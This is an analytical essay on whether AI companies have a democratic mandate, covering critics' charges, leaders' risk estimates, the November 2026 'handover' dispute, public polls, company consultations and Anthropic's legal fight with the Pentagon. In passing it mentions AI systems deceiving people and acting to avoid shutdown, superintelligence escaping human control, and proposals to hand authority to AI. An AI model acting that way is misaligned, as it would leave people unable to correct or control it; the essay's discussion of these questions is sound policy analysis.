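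The charge of tyranny doesn't depend on this speculation about motives. If a few people can impose a grave risk on everyone else without permission, that is objectionable whether they want to upload their minds or cure malaria. Torres comes close to this argument by quoting a friend, Monika Bielskyte, who says that designers must always design with people and cannot design for them, a principle Addams might also have urged on Pullman.

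Lovely avoids most of these problems by starting from what Amodei says he wants:

1. Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI.
2. By his own account, AI will be a general substitute for human labour, and a very powerful form of it could arrive as soon as next year.
3. For a technology that transformative, a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build it at all.
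4. Amodei has already settled that question, and at most he offers the public some input later.

Lovely concludes that Amodei's actions are incompatible with a truly democratic approach to AI. To support the fourth premise, he cites an exercise in which Anthropic and a non-profit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He calls this little more than "market research", because the company decided what to do with the answers. He also points out that Amodei described joint oversight by elected governments as "the work of years", although Amodei expects the technology much sooner.

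The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people have power when they can keep a question off the agenda, as well as when they win a vote. For example, a father who asks his daughter whether she wants the red coat or the blue one has already decided that she will wear a coat. Lovely complains that AI companies consult people in this way.

A defender should attack the premise that democracy would begin by deciding whether to build AGI. Democracies usually let people make things unless a law forbids it, and legislatures step in later if needed. Amodei has not taken the question away from Congress, either. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence, and Congress is free to pass it.

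But permission by default works only if the legislature can change its mind afterwards. A country can take a drug off the market, but it might not be able to withdraw a superintelligence that has escaped human control or made most workers unnecessary. Lovely's premise is therefore convincing for technology whose effects nobody can reverse, and much less so for a chatbot that helps people write emails. The same companies build both, though, and no one knows exactly where the boundary between them is.

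Lovely adds that the public would never vote for AGI. He may be right, but his argument doesn't depend on that prediction, because people can reasonably object to not being asked about something even if they would have accepted it.

### How likely do the leaders think catastrophe is?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026). How serious that charge is depends partly on the odds. Torres gives several, but some look different in their original context.

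Torres reports that Amodei sees a 25% chance of AI killing everyone. In September 2025, Amodei actually gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Torres also quotes Altman as saying that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. Altman did say that at a 2015 conference, but Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* records that he added, "in the meantime, there'll be great companies", which makes it sound like a joke. He spoke more seriously in 2023, when he described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us", a phrase quoted in the headline of Bove (2023), *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*. But he was describing how bad the outcome could be and gave no probability.

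Elon Musk's 20% figure did refer to annihilation. Demis Hassabis says only that the chance isn't zero and probably isn't negligible. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. They were describing different outcomes over different periods, so averaging their numbers would be a mistake.

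The charge doesn't depend on the higher figures, because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. However, the leaders were estimating the danger from AI as a whole, and each company is responsible only for the part it adds. Amodei in effect defends Anthropic by arguing that it reduces the overall danger.

Torres asks us to imagine the head of McDonald's announcing a 25% chance that everyone who eats its burgers next year will die. People could avoid that risk by eating somewhere else. Torres's other example, a fertiliser company whose new compound might blow up North America, is closer to AI because the victims needn't be customers. The authorities would presumably shut that company down within hours.

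AI companies are still operating partly because many people don't believe the warnings about AI. The Nation called them a marketing strategy and said there was no existential threat. But a critic can't consistently accuse the same executive of inventing the danger and of knowingly exposing everyone to it. An executive who exaggerates the danger is misleading the public, while one who is sincere is taking what he believes is a real risk with other people's lives. Both would be disrespectful, but only the second supports the charge that AI leaders are gambling with our lives.

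### Replacing people and deciding for them

Critics use "replace" to mean two very different things. AI might replace a translator by doing her job, or replace humanity by outliving it. Torres gets from the first meaning to the second partly by citing AI leaders' personal beliefs and choices, such as Altman's decision to sign up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain. But Altman's choice about his own brain is weak evidence of what he wants to happen to other people.

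Disconnect gives a better-known example from an event in India in February 2026, where Altman answered a question about AI's energy use by saying that people take energy to train too, about 20 years of life and all the food they eat in that time. Marx infers that Altman values people no more than machines. The remark was crass, but Altman was comparing how much energy each needs to become intelligent, not what each is worth. Public, another newsletter, goes much further and links the outlook of Anthropic's founders to an ideology that has justified mass sterilisation. Part of its evidence is that Amodei took the title of an essay from a 1967 poem about machines watching over people.

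The evidence about jobs is much stronger. Amodei has written that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans", and Lovely quotes this against him. Amodei wrote it while warning about job losses, so it doesn't show that he looks down on workers. But his company sells the substitute, and someone who loses her job to it may not care whether he regrets that. It matters a great deal to her whether she had any say in the change or gets any share of the gains.

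The charge that AI leaders think the public is too slow or ignorant to decide also relies on incomplete quotations. The Nation quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said in 2023 that nobody outside the industry could understand what AI makes possible and that no one in government could get it right. The essay concludes that he wanted the technology companies alone to regulate AI. But Schmidt went on to say that once the industry had roughly got it right, the government could put a regulatory structure around it, which still puts the companies first but gives the government a role.

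Amodei made a milder remark of this kind in February 2026. He suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's principles, but said he wouldn't give them any today "because the legislative process is so slow", according to Obsolete. He may well be right about the speed. In Darwall's terms, a low opinion of how fast Congress works is a failure of appraisal respect at most. It becomes a failure of recognition respect if Amodei treats the slowness as a reason to decide for people without their input. Waiting for Congress has real drawbacks, but they don't by themselves entitle him to do that.

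### The handover dispute of November 2026

In autumn 2026 AI leaders began to accuse one another, usually without naming each other, of wanting to hand society over to machines. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already raised this possibility in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that he says gives only his own views. He argues, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* does, that competition could lead owners to let AI run their companies, and that people could lose control of the economy as a result. Ball thinks many people in AI expect something like this but rarely say so.

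On 18 November Altman told the New York Times that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He said this could happen by accident or by design. Earlier that month he called offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their agency "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times.

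Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* has Altman refusing to be a Labrador himself but adding, "I want my kids to be Labradors." Since he argues for human control in the rest of the article, the quotation is presumably missing a "don't". The comparison comes from Musk, who has long said that people will be like pets to a superintelligence. Musk means this as a warning, and he has backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

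On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and that the industry should question its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, though nobody had yet verified the proof. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang but noted that he hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

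Three days later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that rivals were objecting to a common view inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relies on unnamed sources for all of this and doesn't say how many employees hold the view or how senior they are. A consensus "among some employees" could describe a dozen people. Mowshowitz suspects in *Being Against Handoverism* that the "top AI executives" in the report mostly refers to OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

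The report's only document was an old slide, made public in a lawsuit, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and gives more of its wording. Kaplan was asking what the company's vision was for the next five, ten or 15 years. The utopia phrase appears in brackets, followed by a remark that 15 years equals infinity. It reads like an informal prompt for discussion, and perhaps partly like a joke. The slide shows that a founder had the idea in mind, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic adopted it. Kaplan has since called letting AI improve itself without limit "the ultimate risk" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

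Mills also quoted several of Amodei's past remarks, which vary a lot in how well they support the accusation:

- In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. He was talking about scientific laboratories, where he expected AI to take over the professor's role. The Straits Times leaves this out, which makes the remark sound like a forecast about government.
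- In February 2026 he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills notes that he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.
- The same month he said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy. He replies that he risked his company's future by refusing to let anyone use its existing models for such weapons.
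- In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems give people resources for whatever the systems think worth rewarding. He offered this as one of several possibilities and said that all of them had serious problems.

Amodei denied the accusation the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit prints in full. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to decide better or faster than democracies, and that the argument against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He called handing government to AI a terrible idea, but said he had mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's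 AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

In a follow-up carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Axios replied that people familiar with the company still called the belief common. Both accounts could be true, because Amodei was describing his own opinion and the sources were describing his employees' opinions. His public record mostly supports him. But his distinction between tasks and government is hard to maintain in the economy he imagined in 2024, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

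Mowshowitz thinks none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and the only real alternative he knows of is not to build it. If he is right, Altman and Wang are open to the same criticism as Amodei, even if they sincerely oppose a handover.

### How good are the replies?

Defenders can point out that AI leaders have warned the public and asked for rules. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a plan to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years (Fortune, 2025). The next month, Altman complained at a Federal Reserve conference that the companies kept giving warnings and "the world is not taking us seriously", according to News From The States. In September 2026, executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

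AI leaders' requests for regulation are good evidence against the claim that they despise the public, because people who feel contempt for a legislature don't usually ask it to restrict them. The requests also weaken the charge that the leaders praise democracy but ignore it. However, in 2023 Altman asked for regulation in America and threatened to leave the European Union over its rules. He withdrew the threat within days.

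But the reply does little about the risk of death. A "Beware of the dog" sign helps people who can stay out of the garden, but it is useless if the dog is loose in the street. A warning may even make the offence worse, since the law generally treats knowingly taking a serious risk with other people's lives more harshly than failing to notice the risk.

Another reply is that societies have put very few technologies to a vote. Nobody held a referendum on electricity, the car or the internet, and it would be odd to accuse their inventors of contempt. This is a fair answer to Torres's complaint that the companies never asked whether people wanted chatbots, but it is less convincing for a technology whose makers say it might kill everyone. Countries have sometimes voted on technologies that frightened people. In 1978 Austrians narrowly rejected nuclear power in a referendum after the country's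 first plant had been completed, and the plant never opened.

Historical precedent also does little to answer the charge about replacing workers. British mill owners installed power looms without asking the hand-loom weavers, but most of those weavers had no vote on anything else either. People have treated workers this way before, but few would now call it respectful.

The last reply is that AI leaders sincerely believe they are helping people, and that this is the opposite of contempt. If they are sincere, this answers the charge that they feel contempt, and their critics have produced little evidence that they aren't. It also answers the claim that they want to replace humanity, since Altman and Amodei both say they want people to keep control. But it doesn't answer the charge that they treat the public as unfit to decide, because a paternalist always believes he is helping. Pullman probably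 believed he was helping his workers, but they still had no say over their rent.

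## Has the public been asked, and does asking it give companies a mandate?

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public how AI should behave. Pollsters have asked far more people whether they trust the companies and whether anyone should build superintelligence. Pollsters can ask whatever they like, but nobody has to act on the results. The companies choose the questions in their own consultations, although they are able to act on the answers.

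### Trust in the companies, and in governments

*Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 33% of American adults told Pew Research Center they had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about.

A CNBC and Generation Lab survey asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted particular leaders to act responsibly on AI. About 76% distrusted Dario Amodei, 74% distrusted Sundar Pichai, and around 70% distrusted each of Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. Amodei did worse than Musk despite having asked for more regulation than most of his rivals, which may be partly because some respondents didn't know who he was. The results for Satya Nadella, whom 35% trusted and 65% didn't, add up to 100%, which suggests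 that the survey had no option for people who didn't recognize a name.

People who distrust the companies don't necessarily trust the government. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for *Americans and AI* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had become more sceptical of the government than Republicans were, so some of them were probably judging the administration in office rather than regulation in general.

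Most Americans still want rules for AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* adds that the pollster interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September and told them in the question that such standards might slow AI down. People can distrust a government and still want rules from it, just as people who think their local police are ineffective usually want better police.

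*Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said one of the few ways the industry could earn trust was by "actually curing cancer". Earning that trust wouldn't by itself give Anthropic the right to decide for the public, though he may be right about what would change people's minds.

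Opinion of AI is often more favorable outside the United States. For a 25-country survey, Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed 28,333 adults outside the US between January and April 2025. In the median country, 55% had at least some trust in their own government to regulate AI, compared with 44% in the US, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites Ipsos surveys in which the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and nine in China between 2022 and 2025. An American poll therefore can't represent world opinion, although people often quote one as if it did.

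### The Statement on Superintelligence and its poll

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the Institute funds Transformer's publisher.

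Alongside the statement, the Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette had conducted online between 29 September and 5 October. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description that respondents read first, which defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. When the pollster asked how such AI should be developed, 30% said never, and another 34% said only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. About 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the rest were in between or unsure.

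That is strong evidence that most of these Americans didn't want companies to carry on as they were, but weaker evidence for some of the claims people have drawn from it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He got that figure by subtracting the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". But the other 95% include people who had no opinion and about 11% who were happy with normal business processes, which at present amount to a race.

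The statement also sets two conditions, safety and public buy-in, but the answer chosen by the 34% mentions only safety. They might be content for scientists to certify superintelligence as safe and for companies to build it without asking anyone else. When the pollster asked who should decide, international scientific organisations and government regulators ranked highest, and technology companies came fourth.

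Respondents could also support several policies at once, so a politician could find majority support for almost any policy except inaction. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software were both among the three most popular approaches, although governments regulate those two very differently.

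Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Of those with high scores on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was safe or never built, compared with 49% of those with low scores. The gap suggests that ignorance alone doesn't explain the public's worry, but part of the gap comes from the choice of quiz questions. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believed those things would score higher and also have a reason to worry.

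### How much does the wording matter?

In autumn 2026, Americans answered several questions about slowing AI down, and the results vary a good deal. The figures below come from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The questions are paraphrased.

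| Pollster | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, September | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC | US adults, autumn | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, to 20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
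| Public First for Politico | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | Should AI development pause because of the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |

Support for a pause is 20 points lower in the last row than in the first. Data for Progress described a proposal and asked whether respondents supported it, and people tend to say yes to proposals that sound sensible. Public First gave respondents an argument for each side. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the poll, the argument for continuing was that more powerful models would bring humanity great benefits. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because likely voters differ from other adults, and the bill also included a ban that some people may have liked more than the pause.

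Public First asked the same question in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, with more than 2,000 people in each. In the six countries, 45% to 51% wanted a pause and 31% to 40% wanted to continue. So even with the less favourable wording, more people wanted a pause than wanted to continue, though those wanting a pause were usually not a majority.

Poll results differ even more sharply on competition with China. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 American adults between 16 and 18 September, most said the US must develop AI faster than China. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished two days later made people choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. Most people apparently want both but rank safety higher if they can't have both. Quoting only one of these polls to Congress would give it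 a very misleading idea of what voters think.

### Do people consent by using the products?

Defenders of the companies can point out that people keep using AI while telling pollsters they dislike it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), based on a survey in early October, found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, while a larger share than either used it every week. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll published that month found that 57% thought AI was bad for society but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

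These answers are more consistent than they may seem. A woman can drive to work every day and still want speed limits, and giving up her own car wouldn't slow anyone else down. Similarly, a student who stops using ChatGPT loses a useful tool without affecting whether OpenAI trains its next model. Some people use AI because their employer tells them to. Use is good evidence that people find today's products helpful, but hardly any evidence that they accept the risks of superintelligence, which nobody can use yet.

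Critics can misread the public too. Garrison Lovely writes in Obsolete that people wouldn't vote for the race to build AGI. He may be right about the race, since only 5% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted AI at the level of human experts "as quickly as possible". But only 17% said nobody should ever build it, while 40% wanted companies to wait until it was proven controllable and safe. CBS also found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely.

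### What happened when the companies asked

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a *constitution*, a written set of principles. In the original method, the model criticises its own answers against these principles and rewrites them, then learns from an AI system's judgements about which of two answers follows the principles better. Anthropic's staff wrote the first constitution. In 2023 the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried letting the public write one in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI.

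The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who knew very little about AI. On a website, participants read statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted to agree, disagree or pass. They could also add statements for others to vote on. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, kept the statements on which different groups of voters agreed, and rewrote them as principles a model could learn from.

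Anthropic then trained two small models, neither of them a product, one on the public's constitution and the other on its own. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test that covered nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. The clearest effect on a product came in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it had added a principle from this experiment about respecting disability rights. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

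The participants therefore had some influence, but only over how the model talks, and Anthropic could have ignored them. The method also filtered out disagreement. Some participants wanted the AI to put individual liberty ahead of the common good and others wanted the reverse, so neither statement was included. That makes sense if the aim is a list everyone can accept, but people need politics mostly for the questions they disagree on, and somebody still had to decide how Claude would handle those.

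OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to design democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners' experiments included video discussions between strangers and chatbots that interviewed people about their values. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being. The most direct outcome was a new team at OpenAI to collect public input.

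In August 2025, that work produced something closer to a consultation. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible model answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI made some changes and rejected others. For example, it refused to allow political messages tailored to particular groups because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. That was probably wise, but OpenAI made the final decision, and participants had no way to appeal it.

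Meta has given people more time to think in its *community forums*, which it ran with researchers at Stanford University using a method called deliberative polling. Participants fill in a survey, read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small groups by video, question experts, and then fill in the survey again. In 2022, around 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US discussed how AI chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem. By the end, participants knew much more about the question than someone answering a phone poll. Stanford published the results, so the public can at least compare them with what Meta does. However, Meta promised only to let the results inform its work, and it is hard to trace any particular feature of its chatbots to them.

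Meta once offered its users more than this. From 2009, when it was called Facebook, it let them vote on changes to its rules and promised to obey the result if 30% of active users took part. With a billion users by 2012, that meant some 300 million voters, which was almost impossible to reach, so the promise gave users very little power. In December of that year about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the changes, which included abolishing the votes. Facebook treated the result as advice and abolished them.

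### Abiri's missing community

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks that exercises like these would fall short even if companies ran them perfectly. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that AI lacks legitimacy, in the social scientists' sense, in two ways. One is opacity, because people can't follow how a model reached a particular decision. A published constitution helps a little because people can read and debate its general principles, but it doesn't explain any single answer.

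The other is what he calls the *political community deficit*. A judge in Ohio applies rules that the people of Ohio, or their representatives, made and can change, and she shares enough of their life to know roughly what they mean by "reasonable" or "offensive". A model works from statistical patterns and principles that a company intended for users everywhere. No particular community wrote those principles or can recognise them as its own. Abiri says that by choosing them, Anthropic is in effect asking the public to trust it with political decisions.

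Surveying 1,000 Americans solves only a small part of this problem. The participants resembled the American public, but the public didn't choose them, mostly didn't know about them and couldn't replace them. The participants also never met, so they never had to persuade one another of anything.

Abiri proposes instead that each country or other jurisdiction, rather than the company, choose an AI model's values by writing its own AI constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Companies would still do the engineering, but the law would require them, or give them strong incentives, to train any frontier model they offered there on that constitution. Special AI courts would settle what its principles mean in disputed cases, and developers would use the rulings as further training examples.

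He calls this a thought experiment, and it assumes that training on a constitution works as well as its developers claim. A majority might write a constitution that treats a minority badly, so the AI constitution would need the protections that ordinary constitutions have. A government could also impose the rules without letting the public draft them. China already requires chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", which ties its models to the state but only weakly to the citizens who have to use them. Abiri's proposal also doesn't protect people in one country from a dangerous model that a company builds and releases in another.

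Abiri's idea differs from ordinary regulation in requiring public drafting, which he has since insisted on more generally. He wants people to have a real chance to challenge decisions, and he wants rules for AI to take a familiar form and come from places whose authority people already accept, which excludes a survey on a company's website.

### Is it only market research?

Lovely's complaint that Anthropic's consultation was disguised "market research" is partly unfair. Anthropic and OpenAI asked people what rules should apply to everyone's chatbot, not just their own, whereas market researchers ask what people would like to buy. Anthropic also had no obvious commercial reason to publish the method and results in such detail.

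The comparison does hold for power, though, because a company that asks people about an AI's values is as free to ignore their answers as a car maker that asks 1,000 drivers about seat covers. In a 1969 article, the planner Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of citizen participation with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle and classed it as tokenism, because people who are only consulted have no assurance that anyone will take their views into account. The AI companies' exercises all belong around that rung.

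One reply is that some public input is better than none. Somebody has to decide how Claude answers questions about disability, and if 1,000 members of the public noticed something that Anthropic's staff had missed, disabled users are better off. Anthropic can't yet share the decision properly, but that is a poor reason for it to decide alone.

That is a good reason to hold consultations, but not to treat them as permission. They can also do harm if they make people think the public has already had its say. An executive who can point to a consultation may find it easier to tell a legislature that it needn't act. Companies can avoid this by accurately describing the exercises as advice on a few questions the company picked. OpenAI was at least honest about this when it said its grants would bind nobody.

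### What would turn consultation into a mandate?

Theories of authorisation disagree about a lot, but a process that met the following conditions would satisfy most of them:

- The result binds the company, or at least sets off a further step that the company can't prevent.
- The options include not building the system.
- It is clear in advance who counts as the public, and those people choose the decision-makers or have an equal chance of being one.
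- People can come back to the question and change their answer.

None of the companies' exercises met the first two conditions. Polls have sometimes included the option of not building, but their results are not binding. Navigator's figures show why the fourth condition is needed. In September 2026, unfavourable views of AI led favourable ones by nine points, but a month later favourable views led by one point, so a company could not rely on either result as a permanent answer.

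Governments have met these conditions before. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia set up a citizens' assembly to review how it elected its legislature. Officials drew names at random from the voters' list until they had a man and a woman from each of the 79 districts, and then added two Indigenous members. The 160 members spent most of a year taking lessons from experts, holding 50 public hearings and arguing among themselves. They were free to recommend keeping the existing system, but voted 146 to 7 to recommend replacing it.

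The government had promised beforehand to hold a referendum if the assembly recommended a change, so politicians who owed their seats to the old system couldn't quietly drop the idea. In May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the new system, but it failed because the government had required 60%. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% supported it.

The assembly's only formal power was to put one question on the ballot, which voters then decided. Even that made it fundamentally different from anything OpenAI or Meta has tried. Under the same rules, Anthropic's 1,000 participants could have recommended that the company not train its next model, and Anthropic would have had to put that recommendation to a vote it might lose.

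Governments also hold consultations and then disregard them. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly chosen French citizens for ways to cut carbon emissions, and promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". He later rejected some, and his government weakened many others. The members were furious, but they had no more recourse than people who answer a company's survey. British Columbia's assembly was different because the government committed to a referendum before it knew what the assembly would say.

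AI companies could fairly object that all this took years, while models change every few months. An assembly would be a poor way to decide how a current chatbot should answer medical questions. But the question of whether to build superintelligence won't go out of date within months, and people may not be able to reverse the decision.

Deciding who should take part is harder. British Columbia's new electoral system would apply to the province's voters, but everyone would live with superintelligence, and there is no worldwide voters' list. An American assembly could give an American company permission from Americans, which is much more than it has now, but it would still leave out the hospital in Nairobi. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly chose about 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change. They presented a declaration at the UN summit in Glasgow,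 but no government had promised to act on it.

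## How do AI companies and governments constrain each other?

Governments can constrain AI companies through court orders or, as large customers, by no longer buying from them. Companies can't ignore these measures the way they can ignore their own surveys. They can push back by refusing to sell, suing, lobbying or funding election campaigns, and Anthropic did all four in 2026.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

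American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

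The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address.

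Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

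Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a memo in which Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic hostile. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

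OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for lawful purposes, but said its contract and technical safeguards would rule out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". Sam Altman conceded within days that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added wording about surveillance of Americans. Some of its employees joined Google employees in filing a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officially, the two companies wanted to prevent much the same things and differed mainly over how much to rely on the government's reading of the law.

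### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law defines a supply chain risk as something an "adversary" might do to a military system, while the other covers "any person".

Lin ruled on the adversary law on 27 August. She held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no proper chance to respond, and had no power to order military contractors to boycott it. She permanently blocked the wider ban, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

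On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under the broader law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating how the product works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes them as accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but they read the law as applying regardless of intent. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, rather than for its views on regulation.

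Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had passed the law to stop things like foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority didn't dispute Lin's view that the adversary law requires a bad motive. Both rulings can therefore stand.

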